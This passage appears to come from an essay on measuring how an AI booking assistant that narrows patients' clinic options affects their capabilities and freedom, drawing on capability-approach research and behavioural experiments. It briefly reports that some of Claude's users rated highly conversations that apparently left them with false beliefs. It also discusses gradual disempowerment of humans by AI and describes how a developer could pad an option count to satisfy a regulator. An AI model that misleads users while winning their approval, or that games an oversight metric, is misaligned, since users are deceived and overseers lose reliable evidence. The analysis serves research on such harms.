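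Economists call c and s conversion factors because they determine what a person can turn a resource into. If the woman's sight fails, more printed books won't help her, but recordings might. If the bus route closes, she needs other transport or a delivery service. For the same reason, an auditor who lists the clinics that answer the phone should also check whether a patient who is hard of hearing could book an appointment.

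### Choosing which capabilities to measure

Nobody can measure everything a person might be or do. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a fixed list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Sen prefers to choose capabilities for each context, as *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains.

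With a fixed list of capabilities, researchers can compare places and years, and a government can't drop whatever it provides badly. If local people draw up the list, it is more likely to contain what they value, but they may leave out things they have learned to live without. To measure AI's effects over time, researchers need to fix at least the core of the list before the AI system is introduced.

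### Counting how many people fall short, and how far

*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), by Sabina Alkire and James Foster, sets out the most widely used way to combine several areas of life into one measure of deprivation. The analyst sets a minimum and a weight for each area, then adds up the weights of the areas in which a person falls below the minimum. Anyone whose total reaches a chosen cut-off counts as deprived overall.

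In this invented example, five residents each need to be able to do four things, which count equally. A cross marks something a resident can't do.

| Resident | Book suitable care | Challenge a work schedule | Reach a person at the bank | Correct their records | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | | | | 0% |
| Ben | × | | | | 25% |
| Cara | × | × | | | 50% |
| Dev | × | × | × | | 75% |
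| Ella | | | | × | 25% |

With a cut-off of 50 per cent, Cara and Dev are deprived. The headcount H is 2/5, or 40 per cent, and the intensity A is the average share they are missing, 62.5 per cent. The final score is

M = H × A = 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25

If Cara also became unable to reach a person at the bank, H would stay the same but M would rise to 0.30. The method therefore captures losses that accumulate for the same people, which separate averages for each area would hide. But the result depends heavily on the cut-off. At 25 per cent, Ben and Ella would count too, and the headcount would double to 80 per cent.

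The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which the International Food Policy Research Institute and its partners launched in 2012, applies this method to empowerment. Interviewers ask women and men about farm production, resources, income, leadership and time. A woman counts as empowered if she reaches the minimum on indicators worth at least 80 per cent of the total weight. For some decisions, she can reach the minimum by saying she could take part if she wanted to, even if she usually doesn't.

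Suppose 60 per cent of women in a district are empowered, and the others reach the minimum on an average of 55 per cent of the weighted indicators. The district's score for the five domains is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.82. That score makes up nine-tenths of the index, and the remaining tenth compares women with men in the same household. The comparison guards against mistaking a poor district for one where women in particular lack power. A study of AI could similarly compare people who depend on an assistant with neighbours who don't.

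### Options that leave no record

Most measures based on the capability approach still record functionings, or what people have achieved. The United Nations' Human Development Index and Multidimensional Poverty Index both do this. Silva-Leander (2011) observes in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom* that more than thirty years after Sen's proposal, nobody had measured a whole capability set.

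Real freedom is hard to measure because only the life a person chose leaves a record. Analysts can try to infer the other possible lives from income or past behaviour, but they must then assume that people behave predictably, an assumption Sen criticised in conventional economics. Silva-Leander points out that nobody could predict a religious fast from a person's food reserves. People also invent new options, so no list of what they could do is complete. Silva-Leander therefore proposes measuring how people make decisions and whether they intentionally achieve things of value.

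This is a strong objection to measuring all of a person's freedom, but a weaker one to measuring part of it. Functionings are good evidence of capability when almost nobody would choose to go without them. A malnourished toddler, for example, hasn't chosen to fast. Functionings are poor evidence when people reasonably want different things, as patients do from a doctor. But researchers don't need to infer which other clinics patients could have chosen, because they can phone all 12 and try to book.

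### Asking people what they could do

For broader areas of life, researchers can instead ask people what they are able to do. Health economists developed ICECAP-A, a short questionnaire for adults, to help evaluate health and social care. It covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, and people choose one of four levels for each. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, the questions use the phrases "I am able to" and "I can have" to direct attention to capability. The developers chose the five areas after 36 interviews about what mattered in people's lives and held 18 more to settle the wording, as *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* describes.

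Most people seem to understand the questions. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people to think aloud as they filled in the form. They made errors in 6 of their 170 answers and visibly struggled with 10. One participant could be independent in many things but was independent in only a few, probably by choice, which is the distinction Sen had in mind. But the word "can" confused others, including a man who wondered whether the question was about being worthy of love. Participants also differed in whether they described what they could do now or what they might do one day.

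People can understand the difference between capability and functioning and still report the same level of both. In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al-Janabi (2017) gave a modified questionnaire to relatives of people who had had meningitis. For each area, 943 respondents reported what they were able to do (capability) and what they actually did (functioning). The two answers were the same in 86 per cent of cases. Capability was higher in 12 per cent and functioning in 2 per cent, although functioning cannot logically exceed capability. Among those who completed every question, 34 per cent reported more capability than functioning in at least one area.

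The identical answers could mean that people were living as fully as they could, or that they treated the two questions as one. The gaps are ambiguous too. People with health problems were more likely than people in full health to say they could have more enjoyment than they did (18.6 against 7.8 per cent). Some may have chosen a quieter life, but others may have been thinking of what they could do if they were well. Al-Janabi did not ask for reasons, so the survey can't separate people who chose less enjoyment from people who couldn't have more.

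### Whether capability answers differ from satisfaction

People answering a standard life-satisfaction item say whether they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, while people answering a capability item say what is open to them. *Braving the waves*, which used ICECAP-A in seven European countries while pandemic rules restricted what people could do, nevertheless classes capability wellbeing measures as subjective. Judging by the data, ICECAP-A measures satisfaction, even though its questions are about options.

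Answers to capability questions differ somewhat from reports of happiness. In a survey of 418 British adults, *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* found that average capability scores followed people's perceived freedom slightly more closely than measures of health or happiness did. But perceived freedom is also self-reported. The scores varied as expected with people's health and social position but did not distinguish people in deprived areas from those elsewhere, so they may miss some differences in what a place offers.

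Capabilities and satisfaction can move in opposite directions. *Social and Individual Subjective Wellbeing and Capabilities in Chile* describes an analysis of the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, in which education was generally associated with higher wellbeing, but with lower wellbeing among the happiest people. This may be because education makes people notice opportunities they lack, or because it raises their expectations beyond what they can achieve.

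Adaptive preferences could distort answers to capability questions too. In the think-aloud study, older people often took "achievement" to mean health, hobbies and family instead of work. Al-Janabi and colleagues saw this as a change of meaning, not a lowering of standards. They were more concerned about a standard health questionnaire, on which a 77-year-old who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility because he was comparing himself with other people his age.

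This is mildly encouraging for capability questions, but it comes from 34 people interviewed once. *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences* warns that patients who have adapted to poor mobility may report little benefit from a treatment that improves it. Answers also vary by chance, so a small change in one person's score means little. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014), people's answers were only moderately consistent when they were asked the same questions again after two weeks.

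Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to answer concrete questions, such as whether they can walk to the shops. Concrete questions are also useful for measuring AI's effects because researchers can check the answers.

### Asking why people act and who decides

The Relative Autonomy Index measures people's reasons for acting instead of their options. It comes from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation associated with Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. In one common version, people rate from 1 to 4 how far each of three reasons applies to them:

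Score = 3 × own values − 1 × wish for approval − 2 × outside pressure

Suppose a patient uses the assistant mainly because there is no other way to get an appointment (4), and less because they want to avoid seeming difficult (2) or think it is a good way to arrange care (2). Their score is 6 − 2 − 8 = −4. A patient who uses it entirely because of their own values scores 12 − 1 − 2 = 9, the maximum.

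This score is a useful check on coercion because it can reveal pressure that a list of options would miss. For example, all 12 clinics might be open while an employer insists that staff use the assistant. But the score can't detect a loss of options, since a person with only one option can still score 9 by wholeheartedly approving of it.

Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010) tried to cover both reasons and options in *Measuring Inequality*, written for the British government. They divided autonomy into reflecting on one's own values, making decisions or freely delegating them, and having a good range of options. Employment statistics would treat a woman without a job the same way whether she had chosen to spend her time on art, had never considered paid work, had a partner who forbade it, or could not find a suitable post.

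The team tested questions in 34 interviews and then in a national pilot survey of 1,071 people. General questions often missed problems. One woman gave herself a high score for control because she made the household's buying decisions, though she had very little money. A man living on about £50 a week before bills said that lack of money only "sometimes" stopped him from doing what mattered, while people with much more money said "often". Questions about particular parts of life exposed some of these problems.

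Questions about self-reflection worked worst. Only one interviewee gave negative answers to both of the main test statements, and in the pilot the answers did not group well enough to form a scale. The researchers instead looked for combinations of answers that might indicate adaptation, such as having little say in a decision but not wanting anything to improve. They recognised that some of these people might have been happy to let someone else decide. The same ambiguity would arise with AI assistants, because many people use them to delegate decisions.

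A question about leaving was more successful. Among people who were married or living with a partner, 12.4 per cent said they would rarely or never feel able to leave a relationship they were unhappy with, compared with 4.5 per cent of others. The pilot was too small to establish rates for the population, but it showed that people will answer the question. The question also covers people who have no wish to leave, who would not appear in records of failed attempts.

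### London and Heidari's conditions for AI systems

London and Heidari use the capability approach to say when an AI system's effect on someone is morally permissible. They define a person's real freedom as the set of lives open to that person that keep every basic capability above a minimum. Their first condition is that an AI system must not empty this set. The condition is deliberately weak, since a system that left a person only one such life would still meet it.

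Their second condition protects what the person values. For each of the best lives previously open to someone, there must still be one at least as good by that person's own standards. A life counts among the best if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Suppose a job seeker cares about career and family, and could have any of these lives:

| Life | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
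| Demanding job in another city | 8 | 3 |
| Part-time job near parents | 5 | 7 |
| Current job with a long commute | 4 | 6 |

The part-time job is better than the current one for both career and family, so an AI hiring system could close off the current job without breaching the condition. If it closed off the part-time job, it would breach the condition unless it opened another life that scored at least 5 for career and 7 for family. Neither judgment requires weighing career against family.

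This test draws finer distinctions than counting options does. A smart speaker that plays music on command adds an option, but London and Heidari consider the benefit weak if it advances nothing the person cares about. Losing access to 7 of 12 clinics would meet the first condition if the patient could still get adequate care, but it would breach the second if the patient's plans depended on the only heart clinic and that clinic was among those lost.

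To apply the second condition, however, an analyst must know a person's considered values, which may differ from their passing preferences. London and Heidari treat these values as fixed, so an analyst using the condition can detect that an assistant has changed them only with a record of what the person valued before.

An older objection to the first condition is that any list of basic capabilities is hard to justify. London and Heidari argue that people who disagree about the good life still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan for their own lives. That is a good argument for including health and practical reason, but it is less clear that everyone needs play or relations with other species. Alison Jaggar argues in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006) that Nussbaum's way of defending the list gives too much authority to the philosopher who writes it. Somebody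 must also set the minimums, which London and Heidari allow to differ for people with profound disabilities.

The objection seems right about lists that claim to cover every human life, but a study of one AI system can use a much shorter list. People who disagree about the value of play can agree that a patient with a heart condition should be able to reach a specialist. They can also publish their reasons for patients to challenge.

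### Three questions for the clinic's patients

Asking concrete questions and testing the answers looks like the most promising of these techniques for measuring AI's effects. The Alkire-Foster method could then show whether the same people are losing options in several areas of life. Its minimums detect hardship rather than loss, so it would need one change. A patient who has lost some options but still has 5 suitable clinics is above any reasonable minimum. To detect disempowerment, an analyst could instead record each important thing that people could do before the assistant arrived and can't do now.

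A survey of the clinic's patients might ask:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| If you wanted an appointment at each of these 12 clinics this month, could you get one? | Yes, directly / Only through the assistant / No / Don't know |
| Who chose the clinic for your last appointment? | I did / The assistant did, but I could have changed it / The assistant did, and I could not have changed it / Don't know |
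| If you became unhappy with the assistant, could you stop using it and still get the care you need? | Yes / No / Don't know |

The first question lists every clinic, so patients don't have to remember the ones they have lost, and it sets a time limit, so they don't answer about what might be possible one day. The second separates delegation from loss of control. The third is adapted from the British question about relationships. If a patient answers "no" to it, interviewers should ask what would stop them.

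Suppose patients say on average that they could book 9 of the clinics, but test calls by people with similar needs get through to only 5. Patients would overestimate their options by 4 clinics, and many would find out only when they needed one. If they named 3 when 5 were available, the simplest remedy would be to tell them about the other 2. The results should keep "don't know" as a separate answer, because patients who have never tried to book without the assistant may have no way of knowing whether they can.

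## What to conclude when options shrink and satisfaction rises

Suppose the survey and the test calls agree that patients can book 5 clinics, down from 12, while patients' rating of the service has risen from 7 to 9. The structural measure shows a loss and the satisfaction measure shows a gain, so somebody has to decide which to act on. The other combinations of results also have more than one possible explanation.

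| Options | Satisfaction | Example | One explanation | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 4 evening clinics join the assistant | patients use the new clinics | the app got faster, and the new clinics have no free appointments |
| Up | Down | the list grows from 12 clinics to 60 | patients find the list tiring | patients see what they were missing and expect more |
| Down | Down | patients lose access to 7 clinics | patients miss them | fees rose in the same month, and nobody misses them |
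| Down | Up | patients lose access to 7 clinics | patients gladly let the assistant choose | patients don't know, have stopped wanting them or have nowhere else to go |

The last row is the hardest because nobody complains, so nobody may think to check.

### Gladly handing decisions over

Patients who are content with fewer options may be right to be, since choosing a clinic is a chore and many people want to hand chores over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do. Each person judged nine of the 45 tasks, one from each area of life. In 41 per cent of answers, people wanted the agent to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16 per cent they wanted it to do none. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40, physical health 1.95 and mental health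 1.51. About 62 per cent of respondents felt positive about AI, so the general public might want to hand over less.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. But when people open to some automation described what they wanted, 48 per cent of their answers included a request for the agent to do the task itself, and only 8.8 per cent included a request to review, approve or overrule its work. Some people probably assumed they would have that power without asking for it.

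Delegation of this kind doesn't have to remove options. A patient who lets the assistant choose but can still phone any of the 12 clinics has gained an option and lost none. *Who's in Charge?* also distinguishes deference from disempowerment. The clinic example is harder to interpret because patients got the assistant and lost the 7 clinics over the same period, so their satisfaction rating of 9 may reflect only the assistant.

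### People who remove their own options

Sometimes people want fewer options. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists call this a commitment device.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some got an optional tool for setting daily limits on apps such as Facebook and YouTube, and 89 per cent of them used it. A new limit took effect the next day, and users usually could not override it on the spot. The group with the tool averaged 22 minutes a day less social media use than the control group (about 16 per cent), and its members were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Fewer people would probably have used the tool if the researchers had not guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use.

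An analyst who counted the apps these people could open at midnight would record a loss of freedom, even though they had chosen the restrictions themselves and would pay for more of them. Reported well-being would not have helped the analyst much either, since it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations.

However, accepting a restriction is weaker evidence of wanting it than it looks. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Members could choose $80 for certain, or $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, yet 64 per cent chose it for a target of 8 visits and 32 per cent for a target of 16. Members were also offered a choice between a certain $80 and $80 only if they stayed below each target, and between 27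 and 34 per cent chose the conditional payment. About half of the people who chose a contract to go more also chose one to go less, which makes no sense as a way of managing willpower. Fewer people chose the contracts to go more when the researchers first showed them their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go.

Commitments can also backfire. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of savers defaulted and lost money.

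A patient's acceptance of a shorter list is therefore better evidence if they asked for the list, knew what it ruled out and could reverse the decision later. The people who limited their own apps met all three conditions. The patient did not ask to lose the 7 clinics, may not have known they were removed and can't get them back.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Some people value making a decision even when it doesn't get them a better outcome. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this with a game in which a player could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let a partner choose both. The researchers found the point at which each player was indifferent between deciding and delegating. At that point, each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The players later valued the same two gambles with no mention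 of who had made the choices. On average, they valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 per cent more, which means they had been forgoing money to keep the decision.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) used a simpler method with 1,422 people in *Choosing (not) to choose*. For each person, they found two lotteries the person liked equally, then asked how much they would pay to choose between them instead of having someone else choose.

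| Preference | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | none |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

On average, people would pay half as much to choose when a coin toss replaced the other person. What this implies for AI is unclear, since an assistant that gives reasons may seem more like a person than a coin. It is also unclear why people pay to choose. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found that self-reliance was the only significant motive among participants in France and Japan. But people who only wanted to rely on themselves should pay as much to avoid the coin as to avoid the other person. Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* found that the strength of the preference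 also varies sharply across nine countries.

If patients resemble these participants, about half would lose something they value when the assistant chooses for them, even if it chooses as well as they would. The survey of hospital plans by Ferreira and colleagues also suggests that many people value freedom for itself. But more than a quarter of patients might be relieved, and their higher satisfaction ratings could be accurate, with no hidden loss. A standard questionnaire may not distinguish these groups, because what people would pay in the lottery experiment was unrelated to how much freedom and control they said they had.

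### The paternalism objection

Patients might reasonably resent an expert who tells them they have lost power because they can no longer choose 7 clinics they never liked. Philosophers who distrust adaptive preferences face the same complaint. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter tests for which desires count may encourage policies that override the desires people actually have. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if such preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive.

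Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, avoids the objection by judging the options a person had instead of the option they preferred. An auditor could then say that 5 clinics are too few without telling any patient that they were wrong to like the assistant. This seems right as an account of what the auditor may criticise, but it does not show what anyone may do about the shortage.

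Most people seem unwilling to take away someone's choice, even when that person is making a mistake. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant learned about a person who was going to choose a gamble over a certain $4, but only because that person was wrong about the odds. In the first experiment, about 85 per cent were willing to correct the mistake, but only about a third would take the gamble away. The researchers estimate that about a third of people object to removing options as such, while some others were reluctant because they thought the gamble was the better choice.

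Telling patients about the lost clinics, or reopening them, takes nothing away from anyone who prefers the assistant. But the phone lines cost money, and if all patients have to pay for them, those who are happy with the assistant can fairly object to funding options they do not want.

### Losing relative power without becoming worse off

A whole group can also lose power without suffering for it. Europe's aristocrats lost influence as their countries industrialised, but because economies were growing, they did not have to become poorer, and most other people gained. Some participants in the debate on gradual disempowerment think humans could fare similarly alongside AI. People would live off land, businesses and investments, as many retired people do, and the law would protect them from AI systems as it now protects each person from a far stronger society.

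Critics reply that AI systems able to manage capital better than people would eventually own nearly all of it. They also doubt that laws could bind a far more capable party, since chimpanzees could not have used laws to keep humans out of their habitat. *When AI Comes for the Elites* offers a grimmer precedent than the aristocrats, the fall in the number of workhorses from 21 million to 3 million once engines could do their work. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to an AI system with the right aims could be very good and could even increase people's effective control.

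The aristocrats' case does show that a fall in relative power is not enough to establish harm. But the aristocrats lost power to people who relied on the same courts and property laws, and who therefore had reasons to keep them working. People with nothing left to bargain with would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the AI systems. Their satisfaction could stay high for as long as that goodwill lasted, so it would not reveal the danger. The clinic example does not raise this difficulty, because the patient's loss of 7 clinics is absolute and does not depend on what anyone else gains.

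### Ignorance, altered wants and missing alternatives

The case against trusting the rating of 9 is that patients may have given it for the wrong reasons. They may not know that the 7 clinics are out of reach, much as some of Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs. They may know but have stopped wanting those clinics. Or they may know and mind, but rate the assistant highly because it is the only convenient way left to see a doctor, possibly because everyone else has joined.

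A measure that detects one of these problems may miss another. Oberman, for example, measures the loss of means and leaves changes in people's wants to future work.

An experiment on search engines shows how much people's choices can depend on what they have tried. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American computer users, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searches on Google. They randomly assigned Google users to different offers to see how many would switch to Microsoft's Bing.

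| Offer to Google users | Accepted | Of those, stayed with Bing | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a search engine | no payment | no trial period | 1.2% |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose | 58% | 33% | 19% |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later prompt | 81% | 46% after two months | 37% |

Asking people about an option they hardly know can understate how many would want it. The 1.2 per cent figure suggests that almost everyone preferred Google, but many people changed their minds after two weeks with Bing, and 66 per cent of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Moving people to the option and counting who stays can overstate how many want it. The 37 per cent figure is too high because 42 per cent of the people who stayed on Bing without a prompt said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

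### How to inflate an option count

A regulator that distrusted ratings might instead require the assistant to keep 12 clinics within reach. The developer could easily bring the count back to 12 without improving anyone's care by adding 7 clinics that are three hours' drive away, listing 8 doctors at one practice as separate clinics, or keeping phone lines that nobody answers. Padding the list of goals would inflate goal-attainment power in the same way.

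Test calls would show which clinics don't answer the phone, but excluding the distant clinics requires deciding how far is too far. An auditor might count a clinic only if a reasonable number of patients in a similar town use it. That rule would make the measure depend on people's choices again, and it could exclude the heart clinic, which few patients need in any given year.

Counting every possible condition as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, still involves a value judgment, because it makes being able to see a heart specialist worth no more than being able to sit in a particular chair in the waiting room. Few patients would agree. It would be better for patients to rank the kinds of care themselves before the assistant is introduced, so that neither the developer nor the auditor decides for them.

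### A restoration trial for the clinics

Reopening lost clinics to some patients, with other groups for comparison, can separate willing delegation from loss. Suppose the 7 clinics agree to take bookings for a year from a sample of the assistant's users. A researcher randomly divides 1,500 users into five groups of 300:

- **Unchanged:** nothing happens.
- **Informed:** patients get a list of the 7 clinics they can no longer book, then rate the service again.
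- **Restored:** patients get the list and can book all 12 clinics, by phone or through the assistant.
- **Restored with a first visit:** patients also get £10 for making their next appointment at one of the 7 clinics. After that, the researcher asks them to choose afresh where to go.
- **Decoy:** patients can book 7 extra clinics that offer nothing their present 5 do not.

The decoy group is a precaution suggested by the gym experiment, in which people accepted contradictory offers. If 4 per cent of the decoy group book a pointless clinic, a similar figure in the restored group is not evidence that patients missed anything.

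The invented results below show what each explanation predicts. The average rating was 9.0 before the trial.

| Result | Willing delegation | Ignorance | No alternative | Adapted wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after getting the list | 8.9 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Booked a restored clinic | 5% | 31% | 31% | 6% |
| Booked one unpaid after a paid first visit | 7% | 33% | 33% | 29% |

If patients had not known about the loss, seeing the list lowers their rating, and many go back to the restored clinics. If they had known but had no alternative, they learn nothing new from the list, so their rating stays the same, but many still go back once they can. Patients whose wants have adapted ignore the restored clinics until they have visited one. With groups of 300, the margin of error on the gap between 31 per cent and the decoy group's 4 per cent is about 6 percentage points, so chance would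 not explain the gap.

The 29 per cent in the last column may instead be patients who discovered something new, as many Bing users did. The researcher can check by comparing patients who used the 7 clinics before the assistant arrived with those who never had. If 45 per cent of the earlier users go to the clinics but only 13 per cent of the others do, most of the patients who go are returning to something they wanted before.

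A real town would probably produce a mixture. If 12 per cent of the restored group booked one of the 7 clinics, about 8 per cent would have done so for reasons other than novelty. The town could reopen direct booking for them while everyone else kept using the assistant. Like the tests of exit, this trial would fail to detect a collective trap.

Researchers need to recheck even a result that clearly favours willing delegation after patients have lived with the consequences. Suppose 18 patients in the unchanged group delegated gladly in January, but by December they have developed a heart problem that none of their 5 clinics can treat, and they can no longer book a clinic that could. Their average rating falls from 9 to 4, while everyone else's stays at 9, so the group's average falls only to 8.7. In the restored group, another 18 patients develop the same problem, book the heart clinic and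 rate the service 8, which leaves that group's average at 8.9. A researcher who compared only the averages would see almost no difference between the groups.
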